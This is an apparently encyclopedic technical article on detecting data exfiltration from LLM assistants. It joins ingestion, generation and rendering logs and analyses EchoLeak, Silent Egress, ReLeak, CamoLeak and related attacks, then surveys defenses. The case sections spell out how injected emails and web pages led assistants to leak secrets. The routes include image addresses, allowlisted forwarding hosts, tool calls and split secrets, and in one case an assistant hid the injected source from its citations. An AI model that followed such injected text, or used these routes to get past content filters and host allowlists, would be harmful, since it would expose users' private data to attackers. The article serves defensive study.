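# Cross-layer monitoring of language-model pipelines for data exfiltration

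## How an assistant can leak private data, and what it means to join the layers

Cross-layer monitoring is a way to detect when an assistant built on a language model exfiltrates private data, meaning that it sends the data to someone who has no right to it. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies turn a model into an assistant by connecting it to mailboxes, document stores and web tools. Those connections make the assistant useful, but they also let strangers put text in front of it. The usual safeguards check incoming documents, outgoing answers or outgoing web requests. A cross-layer monitor keeps records at all of these points and joins them, because a leak can look harmless at each point alone.

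### One request, followed through the pipeline

Suppose an employee types "Summarize today's unread email". The pipeline is the whole path from the mailbox to the employee's screen, and it has three layers.

At the ingestion layer, software fetches the messages and places their text in the model's context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces an answer. The messages might include a colleague's note about a contract price, a newsletter, and an email from a stranger. The context also holds the operator's standing instructions and the employee's request. Microsoft (2025) describes this step as simply concatenating outside text with the user's prompt.

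At the generation layer, the model writes its answer and may also produce tool calls, which are instructions for the surrounding software, such as to run a search or send a message. At the rendering layer, the application displays the answer. An answer includes an image by giving its web address, and the browser fetches the image from that address to show it. An outgoing request is any network request that the answer or a tool call causes, whichever machine sends it.

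Many systems repeat some steps before giving a final answer. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an application's work into eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivery of the final answer. The middle stages can repeat, with the model planning a tool call, the software running it, and the result going back to the model. One tool call can therefore send data out and then bring outside text in when its result returns. Image loads happen after the eighth stage, when the answer is displayed on the screen, so a log that stops at delivery will miss them.

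### Instructions inside an email

Now suppose the stranger's message contains an instruction to the assistant to do something the employee never asked for. If the model follows it, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, and only leaves text where the assistant will later read it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept.

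Email suits prompt injection well because anyone can send it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security firm Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The emails contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. An injection also doesn't have to be hidden or look odd. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that got past a detector because it read like a routine company policy about onboarding new staff.

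A language model can follow instructions that arrive by email because it has no built-in separation between commands and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains this by comparison with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by keeping command and data apart, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In a language model, trusted and untrusted text become one sequence of tokens and pass through the same computation, as Gupta and Tembey (2026) explain in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*.

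Developers label the parts of that sequence with tags that mark, for example, the user's words or a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels still distinguish the parts inside the model. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell the roles apart. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening and found that its results depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the tags. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with all tags stripped, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words.

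The same team found that this confusion is correlated with leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the injected text registered least strongly as the user's voice to 70% where it registered most strongly.

Better training can lower such rates, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible wherever instructions and data share one representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not rule out prevention in designs that enforce a separation, nor does it show how often attacks succeed in practice. Some injections will get through, so defenders have reason to monitor what happens next.

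### How an image address carries data

After the model follows the stranger's instruction, the private text still has to reach the stranger, and a web address can carry it. An address names a host, which is the machine to contact, followed by a path and often some parameters that specify the item wanted. To load an image, the browser sends the path and parameters to the host, which receives any text they contain even if no image exists at that address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the full addresses that browsers request. Whoever runs the host can then read the private text in those logs.

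If the answer on the employee's screen includes an image whose address contains the contract price, displaying the answer sends the price to that address. The employee clicks nothing and may notice only a broken picture. A zero-click attack is one that needs no action from the user beyond ordinary use of the assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) documents one in Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a single email. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods on December 5, 2026.

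Besides images, Microsoft lists other ways data can leak: links that the user has to click, tools that can write to a public place, and covert channels, in which the attacker learns a single bit by observing whether a tool call happens.

### Being exposed and being attacked

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together leave an assistant open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that reads a mailbox has the first two, and it gains the third if its interface loads images from any server. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

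That is sound advice for design, but it doesn't help much with monitoring. The employee's assistant meets all three preconditions every time it writes a morning summary, so an alarm tied to them would go off each time.

Raising the alarm whenever an email contains an injection would be somewhat better, but many injections leak nothing. The hidden text in the Barracuda emails was meant to produce a misleading summary, which doesn't require sending private data anywhere. Other injections fail. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 attacks against each of two open-weight models, and 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They scored several detectors by the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen, a detector trained to recognize injections did worse on the attacks that worked, scoring 0.637 compared with 0.898 on those that failed. A detector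 that tracks whether the model's attention has drifted from the user's instruction did better on the attacks that worked, scoring 0.949 compared with 0.691. These were adapted versions of the published methods, so the exact figures may not carry over, but both differences were in the same direction on Gemma.

### Four conditions for a leak

The event worth looking for is narrower. It has taken place when all four of these hold for a single answer:

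1. Outside content was in the context.
2. Private data was in the context.
3. An outgoing request depends on the private data.
4. Without the outside content, the assistant would not have caused that request, or the request would have gone elsewhere.

Nearly every email summary meets conditions 1 and 2, so what separates a leak from ordinary business is that it also meets both 3 and 4. If the summary displays a logo from the newsletter, condition 4 holds because the logo would not have been requested without the newsletter. Condition 3 fails because changing the contract price in the colleague's note would not change the logo's address. If the employee asks for train times to a meeting the colleague mentions, the search depends on private data, so condition 3 holds. Condition 4 fails because the search would have gone out even if the stranger had never written. The leak meets both conditions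 because the requested address changes with the contract price, and the request would not have gone out without the stranger's email.

Condition 3 uses "depends on" instead of "contains" because a test for contained text would miss some leaks. An attacker can have the data encoded so that none of its words appear in the address, and in the one-bit covert channel the request need not contain any private text.

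The wording in condition 4 about going elsewhere covers a different problem. He et al. distinguish attacks that add a tool call the task never needed from attacks that alter the arguments of a call the task did need. An employee who asks the assistant to summarize a page and publish the summary expects a request to go out, so the attacker only has to change where it goes or what it contains. Under condition 4, a request to the expected host with private text added should therefore count as a different request.

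The same paper puts a number on this kind of dependence for tool calls. Let *p* be the probability that the model makes a particular call, given everything in its context. Let *p*₀ be the probability when the outside content still supplies facts but has lost its power to steer. The control effect of the outside content on that call is

log *p* − log *p*₀.

If the model would make the call 90% of the time with the stranger's email unchanged and 1% of the time with the steering removed, the control effect is the natural logarithm of 90, or about 4.5. If it would make the call 90% of the time either way, the effect is zero and the employee's own request accounts for the call. A working test has to approximate this quantity, because nobody has a perfect way to remove the steering while keeping the facts, and many commercial models do not expose the probabilities.

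An employee might tell the assistant to "complete the to-do list in this file" when a stranger can edit the file. The assistant then carries out whatever the stranger writes there with the employee's permission, and He and colleagues leave such cases outside what their defense tries to stop. The four conditions would still flag such a case if private data went out. That is probably the right result, though whoever reads the alert will have to work out how much the employee meant to hand over.

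### What each layer can observe

| Condition | Ingestion layer | Generation layer | Rendering layer or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside content in context | Yes, with the source of each item | Text only, unless source labels come with it | No |
| 2. Private data in context | Yes, with access rights | Text only, unless access labels come with it | No |
| 3. Request depends on private data | Has the data but no request | Has the data and the address as written, but no proof that a request left | Has the request but not the data |
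| 4. Request would differ without outside content | Can identify what to take out | Can run the model again without it | Can confirm what left and where it went |

No cell in the last row settles condition 4, because the condition depends on what the model would have done without the outside content, which no log records. An investigator has to identify which items came from outside, remove them from the context, run the model again, and compare the result with the request that was actually sent. Each step uses a record from a different layer. Matching those records requires provenance, which is a record of where each piece of content came from and what it influenced.

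An analyst or another model may not be able to identify the cause of an action by reading the log carefully, because the same action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of outside content (*AgentSentry*, 2026). *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the example of a support agent that issues a refund because a message told it to. The agent made that decision one step before it issued the refund, so it would be a mistake to blame the refund step. When language models read such transcripts and try to name the step at fault, the best accuracy on one benchmark is about 14%. *Causal Agent Replay* instead proposes changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes.

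### Detection and prevention

A monitor built on these conditions detects leaks rather than preventing them. A preventive control, such as a ban on images from unknown hosts, applies whether or not an attack is under way, so it blocks the newsletter's logo along with the leak. A monitor has to distinguish attacks from normal activity, and it will sometimes be wrong.

Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security. His criticism is fair where the detector is the only barrier, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past. Repeated attempts can also help the defender, because they can leave failed tool calls behind. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and recommends enough logging to catch those failures, possibly including the model's full input and output. Logging helps less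 against an attacker who practices on a copy of the assistant elsewhere.

Timing is the harder limit, because a browser can fetch an image in a fraction of a second and rerunning the model to test condition 4 will often take longer. An operator can hold the request until the test finishes, which lets the detector prevent leaks but also means that its errors break images and stall tool calls. If the request isn't held, the alert comes after the price has leaked, but it can still show which data left, which email caused the leak, and who else received that email.

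## Two leaks that single-layer checks missed

EchoLeak was a flaw in a commercial assistant, and the attack that exploited it got past a safeguard at each of the three layers. Silent Egress was a laboratory experiment in which an agent gave its user a harmless summary of a web page while sending a secret key to someone else. Researchers have described both in enough detail to work out what information each safeguard had when it failed to stop the leak.

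### EchoLeak and the safeguards it passed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 the startup Aim Security found that an email from any outside sender could make Copilot send out private data from its context. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May, and Aim published its findings on June 11. The flaw's severity is 9.3 out of 10 in the public vulnerability register, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, so the known facts come from a demonstration rather than a theft.

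The email first had to get into the model's context. Copilot retrieves items that seem relevant to the user's question, so Aim's researchers wrote one long email that touched on many everyday personnel topics. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own account, reports that Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various subjects. A retrieval log would show the same outside email retrieved for unrelated questions.

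At the ingestion layer, a classifier checked incoming content, in this case the text of an email, for prompt injections. The email addressed its requests to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or any other AI, so it read like an ordinary work request. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples might well have helped, but the classifier ran before the model did, so it had no information about what the model would do with the company's documents. Microsoft describes such classifiers as a probabilistic defense, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

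At the generation layer, Copilot filtered out links to outside sites before displaying its answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation with more than one way to write a link. The filter recognized only the common way, so it missed a link written in a rarer one, which the display software then made clickable. The filter had the same gap for images, which made the attack zero-click.

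The filter received the complete address and would have found it by using the same parser as the display software, so missing records from other layers had little to do with this failure. The filter checked links only by their destination, so it did not compare the address with the documents in the context.

At the rendering layer, Copilot's page had a Content Security Policy (CSP), a rule sent to the browser that lists the hosts from which a page may load resources. The policy would have blocked an image request to an unlisted server. Ravia reproduces the list, which has 29 different entries, 11 of them with a wildcard that admits every host under a domain. One wildcard covered Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch an outside address on a caller's behalf. The browser requested an image from a Microsoft host, as the policy allowed, and that host contacted the attacker's server.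 The parameters of the requested address held both the attacker's address and the private data, and a CSP does not check parameters.

Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which would send the browser on to the attacker's server. In Ravia's account, the Teams service made the second request. If Ravia is right, an employer that logs connections from its own network would find only a connection to Microsoft, and the attacker's host would appear only in the parameters of the Teams address.

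Copilot also normally lists the sources for its answers. The email included an instruction never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the list. A monitor therefore has to get the sources from the retrieval software, because it can't rely on the model's own list.

### A reconstruction of the joined record

No logs of an EchoLeak attack are public, so the table below is a reconstruction from the published descriptions. The last column refers by number to the four conditions for a leak.

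| Record | What it would have contained | What it would have established |
|---|---|---|
| Mail server and retrieval log | An email from an outside sender and an internal file, both in the context of one answer | Conditions 1 and 2 |
| Answer as the model wrote it | An image whose address contains text from the file and the name of an unfamiliar server | Strong evidence for condition 3 |
| Browser log | A request for that exact address when the answer appeared | The data left |
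| Second run without the email | An answer without the image | Condition 4 |

Most of these entries would not attract attention on their own. For example, an image from a Microsoft host is normal on a Microsoft page. An answer that draws on a stranger's email and also puts text from an internal file in an image address should be much rarer. No published account includes measurements of ordinary Copilot traffic, so the actual rate is unknown.

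Customers would still struggle to assemble this record from Copilot's standard logs. Microsoft's documented audit fields include identifiers for the files and emails that Copilot used, their sensitivity labels, and a flag for whether the classifier detected an injection, which would have been false for the EchoLeak email. The fields don't include the addresses that an answer displayed or that the browser fetched. The logs also omit the full text of prompts and answers, and TechInformed reports that Microsoft directs investigators to separate tools for that. Customers can therefore check conditions 1 and 2, but checking condition 3 takes extra work and a browser log.

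In a table of mitigations, Reddy and Gujral predict that neither scanning outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses nor limiting answers to permitted formatting would have stopped the zero-click leak. Both predictions bear directly on whether a check at one layer can be enough, but they are informed guesses, not test results. Reddy and Gujral call the table theoretical in its caption and state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments. They also explain a tick in the table as full coverage "in our tests", but this looks like a slip. They give no reason for their prediction about traffic scanning.

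### The same leak in 2023

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, and the title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had reported very similar leaks to Microsoft and OpenAI two years earlier.

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how text on a web page, such as a user's comment or an advertisement, could make Microsoft's Bing Chat add an image to its answer. The image's address contained a summary of the page and the conversation, and the browser loaded the image without a click. Rehberger reported the flaw on April 8, 2023, and Microsoft told him on June 15 that it had a fix. As far as he could tell, part of the fix was a content security policy that allowed images from four Bing hosts.

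ChatGPT had the same weakness. *ChatGPT Plugins*, an archived copy of Rehberger's post about it, credits another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, with finding it a few days earlier. Rehberger told OpenAI on April 9, 2023, and OpenAI replied that displaying such images was a feature and it planned no changes. OpenAI began to mitigate the problem that December, according to Willison (2023). Rehberger also demonstrated a leak that needed no image. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a web page causes ChatGPT to read the user's latest email through one plugin and send a summary out through another.

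A narrower claim that EchoLeak came first still holds. Ravia argues that in earlier attacks the user had to point the assistant at the malicious content, or the attacker could obtain only a restricted set of data. The EchoLeak email arrived uninvited and could stay in the mailbox until an employee asked a suitable question. This difference matters to a company because its staff can avoid odd websites but can't avoid receiving email. Still, chatting about an open web page was ordinary use of Bing Chat, so that leak was also zero-click.

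Reddy and Gujral add that people largely considered these attacks theoretical before EchoLeak, with no confirmed breaches. Nobody has confirmed a breach through EchoLeak either, so it would also count as theoretical by that standard. Rehberger's reports had already shown that the method worked on products in public use.

Microsoft's CSP for Bing Chat named four hosts in 2023. Its CSP for Copilot two years later had 29 entries, one of which provided the exfiltration route. A list of permitted hosts tends to grow with the product, and each addition is safe only if nothing at that host will forward a request.

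### Silent Egress

In EchoLeak, the leaking address appeared in the answer, though the filter missed it. An agent with a web tool can instead send data out in a separate step and leave no sign in the answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a test agent they built at eBay. The agent ran on the open-weight model Qwen2.5 in its 7-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards.

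In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The software automatically fetched the page and added its title, description, body text and link text to the context, which already held a secret such as an API key (a password one program uses to identify itself to another). The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They varied which of four places on the page held the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction was to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

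A request reached the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The placement of the instruction made little difference when the instruction was to send the whole secret. The attack worked in all 30 direct runs each for the title, the body and the link text, and in 29 of 30 for the page description, which a person reading the page normally doesn't see. Across all placements, a request arrived in 238 of the 240 runs where the instruction was to send the whole secret, and in 185 of the 240 where it was to send pieces.

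Lan and colleagues report that the agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, and conclude that output checks would miss most of them. They don't explain how they judged an answer harmless or name any output check they ran. Whatever the exact figure, a filter that reads only the final answer will miss a secret that leaves in a tool call if the answer is a plain summary.

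They also ran an ablation study, testing defenses one at a time. These runs used only the simplest attack, with the instruction in the page's body, no redirects and the secret sent whole. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Defense | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which a request arrived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the operator's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
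| Warning and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| List of four permitted domains | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" or "token" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

The top half of the table is believable. Tags alone made no difference, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that role tags barely affect how a model represents a piece of text. A warning helped somewhat, and adding tags to it prevented three more requests, but with 30 runs in each group that difference could easily be chance.

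The list of permitted domains stopped everything because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly outside it. In EchoLeak, a similar list let the attacker's request pass because it went through a permitted host. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can route data through legitimate sites. Even for a domain outside the list, the fact that no data reached the attacker in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

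"Redirect detection" is an odd name for the rule the researchers tested. None of these runs involved a redirect, and the rule blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths that contain words such as "leak" or "collect". The study's requests went to a path called "collect", so if the researchers kept that path for these runs, the rule was certain to match.

### Results that cannot be right

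The rows for the two content filters have a more serious problem. Without defenses, the agent tried to send the secret in all 30 runs. With the word filter, the table records attempts in only 7, although nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers told the model about the filter. The filter checks a request only after the model has written it, so it should not change how often the model tries to send the secret.

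Lan and colleagues treat the 7 as the number of runs in which the filter fired, and suggest that the model sometimes encoded or reworded the secret in the other 23. But the filter would then have let those 23 requests through, and none arrived. For the filter against random-looking values, they suggest that the model avoids such values when monitoring is active. This explanation also requires the model to know about the filter. A fault in the setup or the counting seems more likely, and until someone finds it, neither zero is evidence that the filters work.

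The random-value filter can also be checked by arithmetic. It uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string spreads over different characters. If the *i*-th distinct character makes up a share *pᵢ* of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

The filter blocks any value that is longer than 10 characters and has an entropy above 4.0. The entropy of a string of *n* characters is at most log₂ *n*, which it reaches when no character repeats. For 16 characters that maximum is exactly 4.0, so the filter can never block a value of 11 to 16 characters, even though it examines them.

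The paper's own example of a key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has 20 characters. The letter E and the underscore appear three times each, and 14 other characters appear once. Its entropy is

14 × (1/20) × log₂ 20 + 2 × (3/20) × log₂(20/3) ≈ 3.03 + 0.82 = 3.85.

The filter would let this key through. It would block the same key written in base64, a common encoding, because that version scores about 4.09. The result therefore depends more on how the model writes the key than on whether the key is secret. Many real keys are in hexadecimal, which has only 16 symbols, so their entropy can't exceed 4.0 however long they are. For a string of digits, such as an account number or a contract price, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3. A monitor with this threshold will miss a large class of secrets.

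The results for split secrets have a similar problem. Lan and colleagues define Leak@*k* as the share of runs in which any piece of the secret appears among the first *k* outgoing requests. Leak@1 was 0.967 when the page asked for the whole secret and 0.263 when it asked for pieces, which they describe as a 73% reduction. They also report a Leak@3 of 0.158 for the runs with pieces, but Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1 under their definition, because the first three requests include the first. At least one of the two figures is wrong, or they computed something other than what they defined.

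Even without that contradiction, 0.263 is hard to interpret. A request reached the server in 77% of the runs with pieces, and even one piece in the first request counts toward Leak@1. So in about half of the runs with pieces, a request arrived but the scoring found no part of the secret in the first one. The model might have sent something else, in which case fewer runs leaked than the headline figure suggests. Or the scoring might have missed short pieces, in which case the attack was no less effective and only the measurement changed.

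The headline figure of 88.1% has the same weakness, because it counts any request that reached the server, regardless of its contents. By the study's own scoring, the first request contained part of the secret in 295 of the 480 runs, or 61%, which is still a high rate of leakage. A completion rate, the share of runs in which all four pieces arrived, would help here, but Lan and colleagues define one and leave it out of their results tables. Their worked example also leaks only part of the secret, since four pieces of four characters make 16 and the key has 20.

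It is still reasonable to expect attackers to split secrets across requests, and a monitor that checks one request at a time would probably miss this. But the study doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much splitting helps them.

The study's false-positive rate of 0% comes from 120 runs with harmless pages, in which the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Those pages did not contain the server's address, so the agent could have contacted it only by making up the address. The runs are a proper control and confirm that the malicious pages caused the requests, but they don't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. Measuring that requires giving the agent harmless tasks in which it has good reason to send requests, and counting how many the monitor flags.

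It is unclear how far the results apply to other systems. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because their attacks were simple, but they also say the setup deliberately favored the attacker, with the secret in plain view and minimal instructions from the operator. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. However, developers also train newer models to resist injections, and the study tested only one model.

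### Whether one better check would have been enough

Better single-layer checks could also have caught these leaks. A link filter with a proper parser would have removed the EchoLeak image, and a CSP that didn't allow the Teams host would have blocked the request for it. In Silent Egress, the software had already fetched the page, so summarizing it required no further requests, and a rule against them would have stopped every attack. The generation layer also had the information needed to compare tool calls with the secrets in the context, which would have caught the whole key as long as the model sent it unencoded.

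The case for joining records depends on what happens after repairs like these. In December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Like EchoLeak, each began with an email. Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had patched the flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* that the security firm Varonis had chained three other Copilot bugs into a one-click attack in June.

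Repairing a link filter would not stop data from leaving through code. A monitor with a joined record could apply the same test to every route, because in each case outside content and private data share a context and a request depends on both. Neither EchoLeak nor Silent Egress tested such a monitor, so this advantage is inferred from how the attacks worked.

It also holds only where someone logs outgoing requests. An employer can log image requests in its employees' browsers. But requests from code in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, would presumably leave from Microsoft's machines, where the employer has no log of its own. Microsoft's documentation described that sandbox as blocking outbound traffic, but the block failed in ReLeak.

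## What to block outright before building a detector

Fixed rules can block many of the routes through which data could leak, so a monitor no longer has to check requests on those routes. Microsoft calls these rules deterministic defenses because they are designed to stop a particular attack whatever the model does, and it prefers them to classifiers where it can build them. Nobody yet has a deterministic way to recognize a prompt injection, so most fixed rules limit what the assistant can read or what data can leave.

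Microsoft lets administrators label sensitive files so that Copilot won't summarize them. This protects the files but prevents employees from getting summaries they want. Microsoft also blocked the image route that Rehberger reported, and then similar routes, such as certain untrusted links.

A deterministic rule guarantees protection only against the cases it covers. Copilot's link filter was deterministic, but it didn't cover the form of link that EchoLeak used.

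### Displaying answers without images or links

The simplest control is to display answers as text, with no external images or clickable links, so the browser has nothing to load. Google did this in Vertex AI's Generative AI Studio, a tool for developers. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* calls this probably the best possible fix for a product that doesn't need those features. Google uses a milder control in its Gemini assistant. Its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes software that blocks external images and removes only suspicious links.

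Blocking images and links affects some products more than others. People who use a coding assistant will hardly miss the images, but a research assistant is much less useful without clickable sources.

The software has to remove the image before the browser receives it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how Copilot's enterprise search made image tags harmless by wrapping the answer in a code block, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser was displaying the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. Anyone who looked at the finished answer would have seen the tag as plain text and might have concluded that the control had worked.

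Developers also have to apply the control everywhere the assistant can cause a request. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini's protections for images and links did not apply to its browsing tool, so the tool could send out a user's saved information and location. Google has since fixed this flaw.

When a model's answer appears in a messaging app such as Slack or Telegram, the app loads a preview of any link in the message, so a link that would normally need a click can leak data without one. PromptArmor, a security firm, found that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this leak by default when people use it through Telegram. Willison (2024) passes on Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages, in which case the user loses only the preview.

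### Listing the permitted hosts

A product that needs some images can list the hosts that may supply them, usually in a Content Security Policy (CSP). Each directive in a CSP sets the permitted hosts for one kind of resource. `img-src` covers images, and `default-src` covers kinds that have no directive of their own. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft by the web standards body W3C, gives the first two policies below as examples of mistakes.

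| Policy | What can still leave |
|---|---|
| `img-src 'none'; script-src 'none'; font-src 'none'` | Requests of other kinds, such as a prefetch, in which the browser loads something early in case the user wants it |
| `default-src 'none'; img-src *` | Image requests to any host |
| `default-src 'none'; img-src https://images.example.com` | Image requests to one host, with anything in the parameters |

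The least restrictive directive therefore determines how much protection the policy gives. With a policy like the third, the browser refuses an image from any other host, however the model came to write the address. (A working page would also have to permit its own scripts and styles.)

A host list can break pictures from legitimate sites, and someone has to maintain it. W3C calls such lists brittle and recommends CSP as a second line of defense against injected content. An operator can find out what a list would break by running it in report-only mode, in which the browser reports violations without blocking anything. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a post on the anonymous security blog trackr.live, sensibly advises doing this for long enough to include jobs that run only once a quarter.

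Redirects are a smaller problem for a CSP than for many other allowlists, because the browser checks every step and blocks a redirect from a listed host to an unlisted one. But according to the post on trackr.live, after a redirect the browser checks only the host, not the path. If an operator has permitted a single folder on a shared storage service, a redirect from another listed host could reach any folder there, including a stranger's.

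Hosts on the CSP allowlist that fetch other addresses are much harder to deal with. EchoLeak used one at Microsoft Teams, and SearchLeak used Bing, whose image search accepts an address and fetches the picture through Bing's own servers. The browser enforces the CSP, so it doesn't affect requests sent by those servers. Varonis advises operators to review their allowlists for hosts that fetch addresses supplied by users.

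A safe list also has to leave out hosts where strangers can collect data that other people send, because such a host can leak data without forwarding it. Willison described a case in January 2026 in which the email assistant Superhuman AI allowed images from docs.google.com. Anyone can create a form there that stores data sent to it in a URL, so the attacker only had to read the form's responses.

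CSP does not cover some connections. West's *Connection Allowlists* gives two examples: looking up a host's name in advance, and WebRTC, which browsers use for live audio and video. West, a Google engineer who also works on the CSP draft, argues that sorting requests by type makes little sense against exfiltration, since a leak through a font request is as bad as one through an image request. His proposal replaces the separate directives with a single list covering every kind of connection. As drafted, it also blocks all redirects, though West expects developers to find that too strict.

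Chrome 152 introduced the feature in August 2026. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that users may be unable to sign in through an outside identity provider unless the site adds that provider's addresses to the list. The proposal is not a web standard, so an operator can't count on every browser to enforce it. The feature also wouldn't stop a listed host from forwarding requests.

### Fetching images through a proxy

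A site that displays images from anywhere can't list the hosts in advance, but it can have its own proxy server fetch each image and pass it to the browser. If the proxy fetches any address it receives, it is another forwarding host, so it needs a way to tell which addresses to accept.

According to SecurityWeek, GitHub finds the external images in a document and replaces each address with a signed address on its proxy, Camo. When a browser requests the image, Camo contacts the original host only if GitHub signed that address. An address that a model makes up while writing an answer has no valid signature, so Camo won't fetch it. Readers still see the images in ordinary documents, but the operator has to run the proxy.

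The guarantee covers new addresses, but an attacker can still leak data through the choice among existing ones. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports a flaw, found in June 2025, that let an attacker get private source code out of GitHub Copilot Chat. According to Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration*, the attack used addresses that GitHub had already signed and encoded the data in which ones Copilot displayed. GitHub responded on August 14 by disabling all images in Copilot Chat.

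### Loading only addresses that are already public

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many of those sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which defeats any check that covers only the first address. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, and people learn to click through them. In January 2026 it described a method that judges the exact address instead of the site:

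1. A crawler, which is a program that visits web pages and records their addresses, builds an index of public addresses. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is in the index, it loads without a warning.
4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. In the second case, the address loads only if the user agrees.

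In the running example, the stranger's image address contains the contract price. Probably no public page has linked to that address, so the image doesn't load. The newsletter's logo probably has a public address and loads normally. But many newsletters also include images with a separate address for each recipient, and those would fail the check even though they leak nothing about the contract. Any page too new for the crawler to have found would also fail.

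OpenAI claims only that the method keeps the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of injections. Data can also still leak through the agent's choice among public addresses, which OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Rehberger still considers the method a significant improvement. He adds that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe for the rest of a chat if the user typed it there.

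His other concern is whether OpenAI's own developers will use the control everywhere. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, pointed out that OpenAI's first check on images, from December 2023, was missing from the iOS app at launch. Rehberger found it missing from the macOS app too.

Anthropic applies a related rule to Claude's tool for opening web pages, which accepts only exact addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned (Willison, 2026, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*). The tool used to also accept links on pages it had already opened, and the researcher Ayush Paul exploited this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. An attacker can put any link on their own page, so a link's presence there doesn't show that it is safe. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

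### Safe Url as a join between two layers

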